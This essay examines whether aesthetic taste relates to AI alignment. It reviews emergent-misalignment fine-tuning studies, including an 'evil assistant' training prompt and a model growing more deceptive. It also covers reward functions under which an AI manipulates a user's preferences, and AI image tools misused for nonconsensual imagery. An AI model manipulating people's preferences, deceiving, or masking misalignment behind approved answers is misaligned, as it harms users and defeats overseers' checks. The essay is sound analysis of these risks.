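In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 conversations about unpopular taste and collected 1,200 answers to the eight standard questions. Of the 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) were misaligned. Another team had reported a slightly lower rate, 4.01%, for a model trained on insecure code.

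The exact rate means little because it depends on how the AI judge scores the answers. An answer counts as misaligned if the judge gives it an alignment score below 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows the results when Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers.

| Judge and method | Misaligned if a score of exactly 30 counts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
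| GPT-4o mini, average weighted by probability | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

Gupta and colleagues reported no results for popular preferences, so their experiment confirms that harmless data about taste can cause misalignment, but not that it does so because the preferences are unpopular.

Newer models may be less susceptible. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, including one of bad financial advice, and measured the change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). The average was 0.565 for the most affected model, but 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be misleading because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Gemma still became considerably more deceptive despite its low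 average.

### A hostile character or a shift in the data

One explanation is that training on such answers leads the model to imitate the kind of character who would give them, even in other conversations. Language models learn from text by many kinds of author, so they can imitate a polite assistant, a harmless eccentric or someone who enjoys giving offence. Training on praise for recorder solos makes a model more likely to imitate one of the last two.

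For an example with invented numbers, suppose that the eccentric character and the hostile character are each ten times as likely as an ordinary assistant to praise recorder solos.

| Character | At first | After one such answer | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 96% | 71% | 19% | almost 0% |
| Harmless eccentric | 3% | 22% | 60% | 75% |
| Hostile character | 1% | 7% | 20% | 25% |

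More examples can't distinguish the eccentric character from the hostile one, because both would say the same thing about recorders. The hostile character's final share depends on how often each type appeared in the model's pretraining text.

Tan and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. During training, they placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each conversation about unpopular taste, and removed it for testing. This model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without the instruction. They interpret this to mean that the model otherwise associates the data with malice, and that the instruction accounts for the malice, so training changes the model's general character less.

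The researcher Owain Evans described a more extreme case in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and composer, and the model began to identify as Adolf Hitler. However, a liking for metallic colours doesn't point to a particular person as those facts did.

The character may not be very consistent. Hao and Andrews (2026) found in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that misalignment appeared on some types of question and not others, which is hard to explain with a single "evil persona".

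Another explanation is that any sufficiently unusual data weaken a model's safety training. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct, harmless answers that all mentioned excrement or something close to it. The model occasionally gave dangerous advice, such as mixing household cleaning products. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions did so much less often. But the crude answers started with a higher training loss (about 6, compared with 3 for the ordinary ones) and both losses ended near 1, so the crude answers had changed the model more.

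Woodruff's comparison may have the same weakness, since a model presumably finds praise for recorder solos more surprising than praise for Mozart. But surprise can't be the whole explanation. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes rewriting Bostock's answers in the style of meditation teachers who see the farmer and the manure as one consciousness. The rewritten answers were even more surprising to the model, with a starting loss of about 7, but training on them led to fewer harmful answers.

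The two explanations are compatible, and a third concerns training. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to misbehave only on the task they were trained on, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. That could explain why misbehaviour spreads to other tasks, though they used openly harmful datasets.

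Readers of Woodruff's note suggested two ways to test the character explanation. The assistant could confess its unpopular taste with embarrassment, as an honest person might, instead of flaunting it. Or the conversation could take place on a doom metal forum, where praising Taylor Swift would be provocative. If misalignment depends more on how provocative the assistant is than on how rare its taste is, the model is probably responding to character. Nobody seems to have published such tests.

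### Would better taste improve conduct?

For anyone who hopes that beauty will make an AI good, the important test is whether training a model on good taste makes it better aligned. The closest anyone seems to have come is Woodruff's control, which used popular preferences, but it could not have shown much improvement because the original model already gave hardly any misaligned answers.

A better test would start with a model already misaligned by training on insecure code. Researchers could train one copy on popular taste, one on refined taste and one on something neutral, then compare how far each recovered. Popular and refined taste need separate tests because they can have opposite effects. A love of Beethoven's late quartets is admired but rare, so if rarity causes the harm, training on it could make a model more misaligned.

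Two small experiments give weak evidence on this question. The meditation experiment also included a version that improved the style of Bostock's crude answers without the mysticism, and the harmful answers continued. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, a student project at Harvard, reports that good behaviour can spread too, because training on aligned answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy. But both subjects are ethical, so the result doesn't show whether teaching a model good taste would also improve its ethics.

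### Taste and conduct in people

Studies of people might seem to offer better evidence that taste and goodness go together. In 2014 the psychologist Jia Wei Zhang and colleagues reported that people who readily notice beauty in nature describe themselves as more agreeable and empathetic. In their experiments, people who had just seen more beautiful pictures of nature were more generous than those who had seen less beautiful ones. In 2018 Julie Van de Vyver and Dominic Abrams analysed a survey of about 30,000 people in the United Kingdom. They found that people more involved in the arts volunteered more and gave more to charity over the next two years, even after adjusting for personality, education and wealth.

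Neither study shows that good taste makes people good. Zhang and colleagues found that positive emotion explained part of the effect they observed, and people in a good mood may be generous whatever caused it. Involvement in the arts includes singing in choirs and meeting neighbours, which require no special taste.

The evidence for refined taste in particular is weaker. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a little literary fiction made people better at recognising emotions than reading popular fiction did. Three research groups later tried to replicate this, and in 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues reported that they had found no such advantage. Even if literary fiction did improve this skill, people could use it to swindle others.

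Immanuel Kant argued in 1790 that taking a direct interest in the beauty of nature is always the mark of a good soul. He did not extend this claim to art, and remarked that experts in taste are often vain and given to ruinous passions. The critic George Steiner pointed out in *Language and Silence* (1967) that a man could read Goethe in the evening and go to work at Auschwitz the next morning.

Steiner's example is compatible with a modest average link, since a few cultured murderers would hardly affect the results of a survey of 30,000 people. But the developers of one very powerful AI need to know how that particular system will behave, and an average is weak evidence of that.

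### The same ratings with different feelings

If beauty makes people kinder partly through how it makes them feel, an AI that only reproduces their ratings may not become kinder. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, compared the ratings and the feelings separately. They used an earlier study in which 511 people had each seen 18 of 347 photographs. For each photograph, people had:

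- rated its beauty, its pleasantness and how much it aroused them, from 1 to 9;
- picked their three strongest emotions from a list of 32;
- clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something.

Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions in Japanese and English. The models gave numbers for seven body parts instead of clicking.

The models' average beauty ratings closely followed people's but were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher. A person's rating was typically closer to a model's rating than to another person's, but closest to the human average. Models and people were less alike in which responses went with beauty.

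| Response | In people, as beauty rises | In the models |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, satisfaction | Rises | Rises |
| Disgust, disappointment | Falls | Falls |
| Awe, entrancement | No clear change | Rises |
| Surprise, sympathy | Falls | No clear change, or rises |
| Sensation in the upper abdomen | Rises | Mostly no rise |
| Sensation in the hands and feet | No clear change | Mostly falls |

Abe and colleagues suggest that text contains too little about interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, for models to learn it. They say safety training may also contribute, because Anthropic's published principles discouraged Claude from implying that it had a body or feelings.

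A language model has no body, so its numbers can only be guesses about human sensation, and some of the gap may come from people and models answering in different ways. The models tested were the leading ones in June 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer too much from a model's ratings. A model can agree with people about which photographs are beautiful without having whatever might connect beauty with kindness in people. The same caution applies to Rusnak's finding that different models represent beautiful images in similar ways.

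### If the link comes from human text

The link Woodruff found may be only a correlation that models learned from human writing. Perhaps writers who praise ugly things are more often trying to shock, so a model that starts to write like them about music also writes like them about other subjects.

In that case, taste could still serve as a warning sign. Developers could ask a model about its favourite buildings as a quick check on whether something had gone wrong in training. But the check would stop working if they trained the model to give better answers, because a misaligned model that had learned to praise Mozart might be just as hostile as before.

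Tan and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a model can have unusual taste without behaving badly. The models trained with the "evil assistant" instruction still expressed unpopular preferences much more often than the original model, but most of the misalignment was gone. If good conduct depended on conventional taste, it should have been difficult to remove so much of the misalignment while the unpopular preferences remained. The result also means that developers don't need to suppress unusual taste to keep a model safe.

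A correlation learned from text would also depend on the text. A model trained only on French newspapers from 1874 might associate a love of Monet with poor judgement, while one trained on later newspapers might associate it with cultivation. Developers could try to strengthen the link they want by adding stories in which lovers of beauty are kind, but the link might not survive further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in a model's early training data affects how well the model behaves at first. All four models it tested still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data.

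If an AI's conduct did depend on its taste, improving its taste might improve its conduct, but any change in its taste could also make its conduct worse. For example, an AI that looked after people because it found them beautiful would lose its reason to do so if it grew tired of them, as the students grew tired of Kinkade's cottages. It would be safer to give the AI a concern for people that doesn't depend on whether it finds them beautiful.

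## Which version of human taste, if any, should an AI follow?

Even if an AI's concern for people didn't depend on their beauty, it would still need some standard of taste to draw a picture or design a house. It could follow the taste people have now, the taste they would have with more experience, or each person's own. It could also serve many tastes at once, or deliberately depart from human taste.

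### Satisfying a taste that the AI can change

An AI that follows people's present taste can also change it, especially if it supplies their pictures every day. Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores every outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. The same person may then score the same outcome differently before and after the AI acts, so it is unclear which score the AI should try to raise.

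Suppose an AI chooses a picture for a woman's wall this year and another next year. She currently rates quiet watercolours 6 and glossy fantasy scenes 4. Living with a watercolour for a year would leave her ratings unchanged, but living with a glossy scene would raise her rating of glossy scenes to 9 and lower her rating of watercolours to 3.

| First year, second year | Scored by her taste at the time | By her original taste | By her final taste |
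|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour, watercolour | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Watercolour, glossy | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Glossy, watercolour | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Glossy, glossy | 4 + 9 = 13 | 8 | 18 |

An AI that adds up her satisfaction as she feels it will choose glossy scenes in both years. It loses 2 points in the first year but gains 3 in the second, and would gain 3 in each year after that. It changes her taste because that produces the highest total, even though nobody told it to manipulate her.

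Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible tastes and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. In their example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total reward from influencing him is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

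Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the AI that chose glossy scenes, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. A system that learns someone's taste once and then serves it is closer to the second column of scores. It would have kept the watercolours, but if the woman already loved glossy scenes when the AI learned her taste, it would go on supplying them and try to revive her liking for them if she began to tire of them. Asking her again every year might not help, since by then she might ask for more gloss.

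An AI that serves someone's original taste can end up changing it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the woman's pictures, assuming that without the AI she would have hung watercolours and kept her taste.

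| What the AI tries to satisfy | Its choice for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | Glossy | Rewards changing her taste |
| Her final taste | Glossy | Ignores any objection she had earlier |
| Her original taste | Watercolours | Can lock that taste in |
| The taste she would have had without the AI | Watercolours | Gives no credit for improving on it |
| Her taste at each moment, with no influence allowed | Watercolours | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
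| Her taste this year only | Watercolours | Misses harm that appears later |
| One taste chosen as correct | Depends on the taste | Someone has to choose it |
| Every taste she could have, compared with having no AI | Watercolours | Often permits only doing nothing |

Whether the watercolours look like the right answer depends on the story. If we replace the glossy scenes with Monet's paintings, the scores stay the same, but the AI looks like a good art teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about the example of Bob, which can describe welcome influence if we change what he learns. A formula that uses only the scores can't distinguish teaching from manipulation. We would also have to know how the change happened, including whether she knew about it and could refuse.

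This makes present taste a poor sole target for any AI that people see often. Carroll and colleagues point out that help is still possible, because people help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### Are generated pictures already narrowing style?

In 2024 Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee published a study of more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. After artists adopted image generators, they produced more and got more favourites per view. Their subjects became less novel on average, although the most novel subjects became even more novel. Their visual style became less novel, both on average and among the most novel works. The artists chose whether to use AI, so the generators may not explain all of these changes.

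Variety shrinks much faster when machines work in a loop. In 2025 Arend Hintze and colleagues connected an image generator to a model that describes pictures, so that each worked from the other's latest output. The chains drifted towards about a dozen motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors, however varied the starting prompts. People normally interrupt such loops by choosing and rewriting, so what the systems tend to do on their own doesn't show where culture is going.

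Neither study measured whether viewers' taste changed, and direct evidence on that is scarce, but the exposure experiments make such a change plausible. If viewers did come to expect polish, their ratings would train the next scoring model to reward more of it, and developers would see this as better agreement with human taste.

### Hume's true judges

If present taste is too easy to influence, an AI could aim at the taste of people who judge well. David Hume gave the classic account of such people in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume thought that beauty depended on human feeling, but also that some feelings were better guides than others. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five qualities:

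- **Good sense**, to understand how the parts of a work serve its purpose.
- **Delicacy**, to notice small differences.
- **Practice** in looking, listening or reading.
- **Comparison** between works of different kinds and quality.
- **Freedom from prejudice**, including prejudice about the artist.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until they empty the barrel and find a key on a leather strap.

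Hume also relied on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, when fashion and envy no longer affected his reputation. This test would help an AI choose among old works, but not decide whether a new building is any good. It can also take longer than even a good critic expects. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, whom he considered far superior, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has stayed popular longer than Addison's essays.

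A common objection is that the standard is circular. Good works are those that true judges approve, but true judges get their skill by practising on good works and comparing them, so we seem unable to identify either without first identifying the other. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can recognise some of a true judge's qualities without knowing which art is good. The key in the barrel, for example, proves the tasters' delicacy even to someone who has never drunk wine. Similarly, developers could test whether raters notice a slight difference in colour, or change their verdict when they learn the artist's name.

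Kivy's reply is weaker for practice and comparison. A person who has compared ten thousand advertisements has plenty of practice, and we can't call it the wrong kind without some view about which pictures are worth studying. HPSv3's developers stipulated an answer by requiring annotators to agree with professional artists.

Even perfect judges would not give an AI a single ranking. Hume allowed that they could disagree blamelessly because of differences in temperament, age or culture, and suggested that a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. His standard would rule out poor judgements but leave a range of good ones.

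### Why should anyone care what such judges like?

Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that the main difficulty was explaining why anyone should adopt the true judges' preferences, rather than circularity. Even if we could identify those judges, and they preferred Henry James to the thrillers a certain man loves, he would still need a reason to give up the thrillers for books that please other people.

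Levinson starts with masterpieces that have lasted across centuries and cultures, which is good evidence that they have an unusual power to reward attention. People who appreciate them fully have shown that they can find such rewards. When these people recommend another work, a man who enjoys only thrillers has reason to think it could give him an experience more worth having, because they know both kinds of pleasure.

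This is a good reason for him to try Henry James, but a weaker reason to keep going if he dislikes the first three novels, because the judges' experience may depend on a temperament he doesn't share. If everyone followed the argument, people would also gradually replace their own favourites with the same approved works. Alexander Nehamas has argued that a world where everyone found the same things beautiful would be desolate.

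Using idealised preferences as a target for AI raises the same questions. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues treat this as an example of choosing one reward function as correct. That choice is hard for taste because different improvements lead to different tastes. A woman might come to love raw concrete after ten years of studying architecture but hate it after ten years of gardening, and either would leave her better informed.

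In Hume's version, the judges can be living people, who can argue with one another and explain themselves. This makes their verdicts much easier to check than an AI's prediction of what humanity would like after ideal reflection. An AI that acted on such a prediction could fill the woman's house with pictures she would love only after an education she never had.

Idealised taste seems more useful for recommendations than for decisions. An AI could tell someone that people who began with her taste often came to love a certain painter, and leave her to find out whether she does too.

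### Fitting a model to one person

Personal taste avoids Levinson's question, because the person whose taste the AI follows is the one who has to live with the result. The usual method starts from general taste and learns how one user departs from it:

1. A general model predicts how people on average would rate each picture.
2. The user rates some of the pictures.
3. The program subtracts the prediction from each of the user's ratings.
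4. It looks for features that explain the differences, such as fog, bright colour or the presence of animals.
5. It adds these corrections to its predictions for new pictures.

When a user has given few ratings, their difference from the average may be only noise, so a sensible program adjusts its predictions cautiously. In a simple statistical model, it should move n ÷ (n + k) of the way from the average towards what the user's ratings suggest, where n is the number of relevant ratings and k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of real differences between people. If k is 20 and a man rates foggy pictures 1.2 points higher than predicted, the program should add 0.4 points for fog after 10 such ratings and 1 point after 100. It has to learn about many features, so it may need many ratings in total.

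In 2017 Jian Ren and colleagues tested this kind of method on photographs from Flickr. The general model's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with an individual's ratings. Ten ratings from that person raised it only to 0.52, and a hundred raised it to 0.55. In 2020 Hancheng Zhu and colleagues trained a model on many people's tastes so that it could adapt quickly to a new person's. Its correlation was 0.56 with ten ratings and 0.67 with a hundred.

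A hundred ratings are not many for someone who uses an image generator every week. Midjourney asked for about 200 choices between pictures when it introduced personalisation in 2024. The result is also respectable, given that the women in Leder and colleagues' experiment matched their own ratings of abstract art at only 0.71 after a week. However, the two figures come from different pictures and measures.

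But a personal model can also lock in a user's past taste. It learns from what the user liked, and if it shows only high-scoring pictures, it gets no evidence about anything else. If a woman rated a hundred pictures in the month after a funeral and preferred muted landscapes, the model might keep showing her those for years. Showing some pictures with uncertain or low predicted scores would help, though she would dislike some of them.

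### Is judging for oneself part of the value?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason for caution that would apply even if the personal model were perfect. *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) starts from a puzzle about aesthetic judgements. We try to get them right, and we can be embarrassed to find that we missed something in a film. If being right were all that mattered, we should defer to experts, as we do about medicine. Yet someone who calls a film profound only because the critics do seems to have missed the point.

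Nguyen's solution is that we aim at correct judgements mainly for the sake of the activity of forming them, which involves looking closely, interpreting and changing our minds. Similarly, people doing a crossword try to find the right answers, but copying them from the back of the book defeats the purpose. An AI that told people what to think of every painting would defeat the purpose in the same way, however accurate it was.

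This counts more against an AI that judges for people than against one that selects for them. A listener whose AI has chosen a quartet still has to listen to it, just as a crossword solver still has to solve the puzzle a newspaper has chosen. And most people don't want to judge everyday objects like teaspoons carefully. People lose more when searching is part of the pleasure. Someone who finds a strange record in a shop and spends a month deciding whether it is any good would miss that experience if an AI took them straight to the records they will love.

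If Nguyen is right, choosing objects with high scores can't be the AI's whole target, even if the scores perfectly predict how much each person will like them. The AI would also have to leave people things to discover and disagree about.

### Many tastes and one default

Guo and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues, whose experiments and audit found narrow tastes in scoring models, both want developers to serve many tastes instead. Guo and colleagues recommend that developers:

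- build scoring and training methods that value different styles, including deliberate departures from conventional beauty;
- let users weaken aesthetic alignment or switch it off;
- use more varied images and a wider range of annotators;
- disclose which criteria they favour and what biases they know of.

They would keep general taste as the default, and they argue that a model can serve unusual requests without making ordinary pictures worse. In their tests, Nano Banana did well on both unusual and ordinary requests. They also compare image generators with photo editors, saying nobody would accept an editor that wouldn't blur a picture because most people prefer sharp ones.

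Taylor and colleagues go further and reject the search for a better universal score. They want measures that describe a picture without ranking it, such as how photorealistic it is. The AVA photography dataset already groups some of its pictures into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such measures, an artist could choose a generator that suits their work. Taylor and colleagues expect companies to resist, because a company that admits different models suit different purposes can no longer claim to have the best model.

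Descriptions make the choice more visible, but someone still has to make it. If a user types only "a dog", the generator has to draw the dog in some style, and many people never change a default. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users rate painterly pictures 8 and photographic ones 3, that the other 40 do the reverse, and that everyone rates a blend of the two styles 5.

| Default | Average rating | Lowest rating |
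|---|---|---|
| Painterly | 6 | 3 |
| Photographic | 5 | 3 |
| Blend | 5 | 5 |
| One of each, and the user picks | 8 | 8 |

A developer who maximised the average would choose painterly pictures and leave 40 people with something they dislike. One who protected the worst-off would choose the blend, which nobody loves. Offering one of each is better than any single default, and generators can easily make several pictures. The system can also learn from which picture a user chooses when they have not yet stated a preference.

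The same solution doesn't work for a town hall, since the town will have only one. The residents need a way to decide, and some will have to live with a building they dislike. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowdsourcing and training on human feedback don't give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept an AI's moral outputs. This seems to apply to buildings too, because a resident who hates the design can fairly ask why an average of strangers' ratings should settle it. Zhi-Xuan's *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an AI with standards that suit its social role and that all stakeholders should negotiate. An AI town architect might have to present several designs and respect a vote, while an AI that decorates a bedroom would answer only to the person who sleeps there.

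### Helliwell's case against full alignment

All these proposals assume that an AI should follow somebody's taste. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that we should not want AI to share our aesthetic values fully. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People usually describe the alignment problem as one of matching AI to human values, and these include aesthetic values as well as moral ones.
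2. AI systems could differ from people aesthetically.
3. People's current aesthetic values are incomplete, and they sometimes fail to recognise good art when it is new.
4. An AI that matched those values exactly would not make such art, so we would lose whatever new value it might have created.

Helliwell supports the second step with evidence from computer vision. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Alice Helliwell*, an interview about the paper, she explains that some systems classify images more by texture than by shape, while people do the reverse. If people like paintings with trees, a system might infer that they like green. An AI might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep producing pictures that seem new to it but identical to us.

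For the third step, the interview discusses Van Gogh's paintings and Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which many people disliked at first. An AI composing in 1913 that perfectly matched its listeners' preferences would presumably have written less dissonant music.

Helliwell suggests that the weirdness of AI images with misplaced features and extra fingers may have a new kind of value. A human artist would not make those mistakes, and some artists who work with AI have tried to make its pictures stranger. Taylor and colleagues cite artists who enjoy such glitches and criticise newer generators for becoming more realistic. If the weirdness was valuable, developers have been removing it by making their models better aligned.

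The interviewers raise the good objection that great new art may satisfy old values in an unfamiliar way. Audiences in 1913 may already have valued power and excitement, and Stravinsky may have shown them that dissonance could provide these. If so, an AI aligned with those values could have written *The Rite of Spring*. Helliwell replies that an AI learns about values from what people prefer and do, so it could not find values that people have not yet shown. This is persuasive for a system that copies ratings, but less so for one that also learns from the history of art, which contains many examples of people coming to love what they first rejected. People also often say that they want art to surprise them, and an AI aligned with that wish would experiment.

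Misalignment is also an inefficient way to find new value. We remember Van Gogh because his work turned out to be good, and have forgotten thousands of painters whose strange pictures were just bad. Someone has to tell good strange work from bad, and a system with alien taste can't do this for us. If it kept showing people its favourites until they liked them, we would face Carroll and colleagues' problem again, and could not easily tell whether the AI had taught people something or worn them down.

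*Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* raises a different objection, that AI-generated works are less valuable than human works because they lack an intentional relation and so give an incomplete aesthetic experience. Even if that is true, a new kind of beauty from a machine could still be worth having, since people value sunsets, which nobody intended.

Helliwell's argument succeeds against an AI that only reproduces what people already like. It is a better argument for giving some systems room to experiment than for building systems with different values.

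### When aesthetic freedom hurts someone

Helliwell presents the argument as support for Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis. On this view, AI should align with some human values, but not necessarily with all of them all the time. Peterson focuses on ethics, where people can be mistaken about what is good for them or for the environment. Helliwell thinks aesthetics offers a clearer example of values that an AI need not fully share.

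She also describes a case in which this freedom would be terrible. Some restaurants serve dinner in the dark so that customers notice the food more. An AI that took the idea further might permanently damage people's sight. The result could be original and might even heighten the other senses as intended. Helliwell uses the case to warn that an AI's creativity could grow unnoticed in a field that seems harmless and later become dangerous.

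The moderate thesis gives the right answer here only if protecting people's bodies is among the values the AI must always align with. The thesis leaves open which values those are. When the interviewers ask how an AI should rank its values, Helliwell calls this a central question for philosophy and doesn't try to settle it.

Peterson proposes comparing a new case with paradigm cases and applying the principle that governs the most similar one. Blinding a customer is much more like an assault than an unusual dinner, so the principle against injury should apply. But the comparison depends on which similarities count. An AI that compared only what people experience while eating might treat the dark restaurant and the blinding as similar, since the customer can't see the food in either case.

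An AI can't rely on beauty to rule out harmful tastes, because harmful things can be beautiful. Stuart (2023), in *The Future Wont be Pretty*, gives the example of a clear and simple experiment that tests a poison on people. *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* argues that even the products of harmful creativity often have positive value for the person who calls them creative. Hume thought that a poem was worse as a poem if it presented vicious conduct without condemning it, while others think that moral faults don't affect a work's beauty. An AI's designers don't need to settle that dispute, because hurting people to make something more beautiful would be wrong either way.

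Respect for individual taste needs a similar limit. Taylor and colleagues report that thousands of men on X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make and share sexual images of women and girls without their consent. An AI that always put the user's request above general taste would have no reason to refuse. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that including more people in training data does not always benefit those people.

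Guo and colleagues want AI to allow content that merely breaks with beauty or optimism, such as horror, decay and political criticism, but not content that "directly harms, targets, or endangers." The distinction is sound, but "targets" is too broad, because a savage caricature of a president also targets someone. A better test would be what the picture does to that person. Holders of public office generally have to put up with mockery, whereas a fake nude takes away a woman's control over how strangers see her body.

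The dark restaurant passes this kind of test because its customers choose to go in and can leave when they like. An AI could invent much stranger dinners without sharing anyone's taste, as long as it had to get people's agreement first and could not do anything to them they could not undo.
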